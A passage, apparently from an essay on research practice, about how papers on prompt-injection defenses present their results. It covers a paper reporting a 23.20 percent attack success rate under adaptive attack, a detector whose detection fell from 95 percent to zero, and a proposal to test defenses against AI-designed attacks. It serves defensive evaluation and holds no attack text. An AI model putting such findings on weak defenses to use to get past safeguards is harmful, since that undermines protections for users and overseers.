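Authors can also soften a bad result by choosing what to emphasize. The MINE paper's opening summary calls it the only defense that "stays usable against a fully adaptive attacker", and the 23.20 percent attack success rate appears only later. That comparison is fair, since the other defenses in that test either let through more attacks or left the model answering far fewer questions correctly. Munirathinam reported the detector's fall from 95 percent detection to zero in the summary, and now describes it as useful only against attackers who have not adapted to it.

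RobustBench reduced this conflict of interest by having its organizers test every model the same way. That is harder for prompt injection, where no standard attack is strong enough to establish whether a defense is robust. *Claudini* instead suggests treating robustness claims as not credible unless the defense survives attacks designed by AI agents. If reviewers enforced this rule, a paper with only static tests would lose its advantage over one that reports its own defense's failures.
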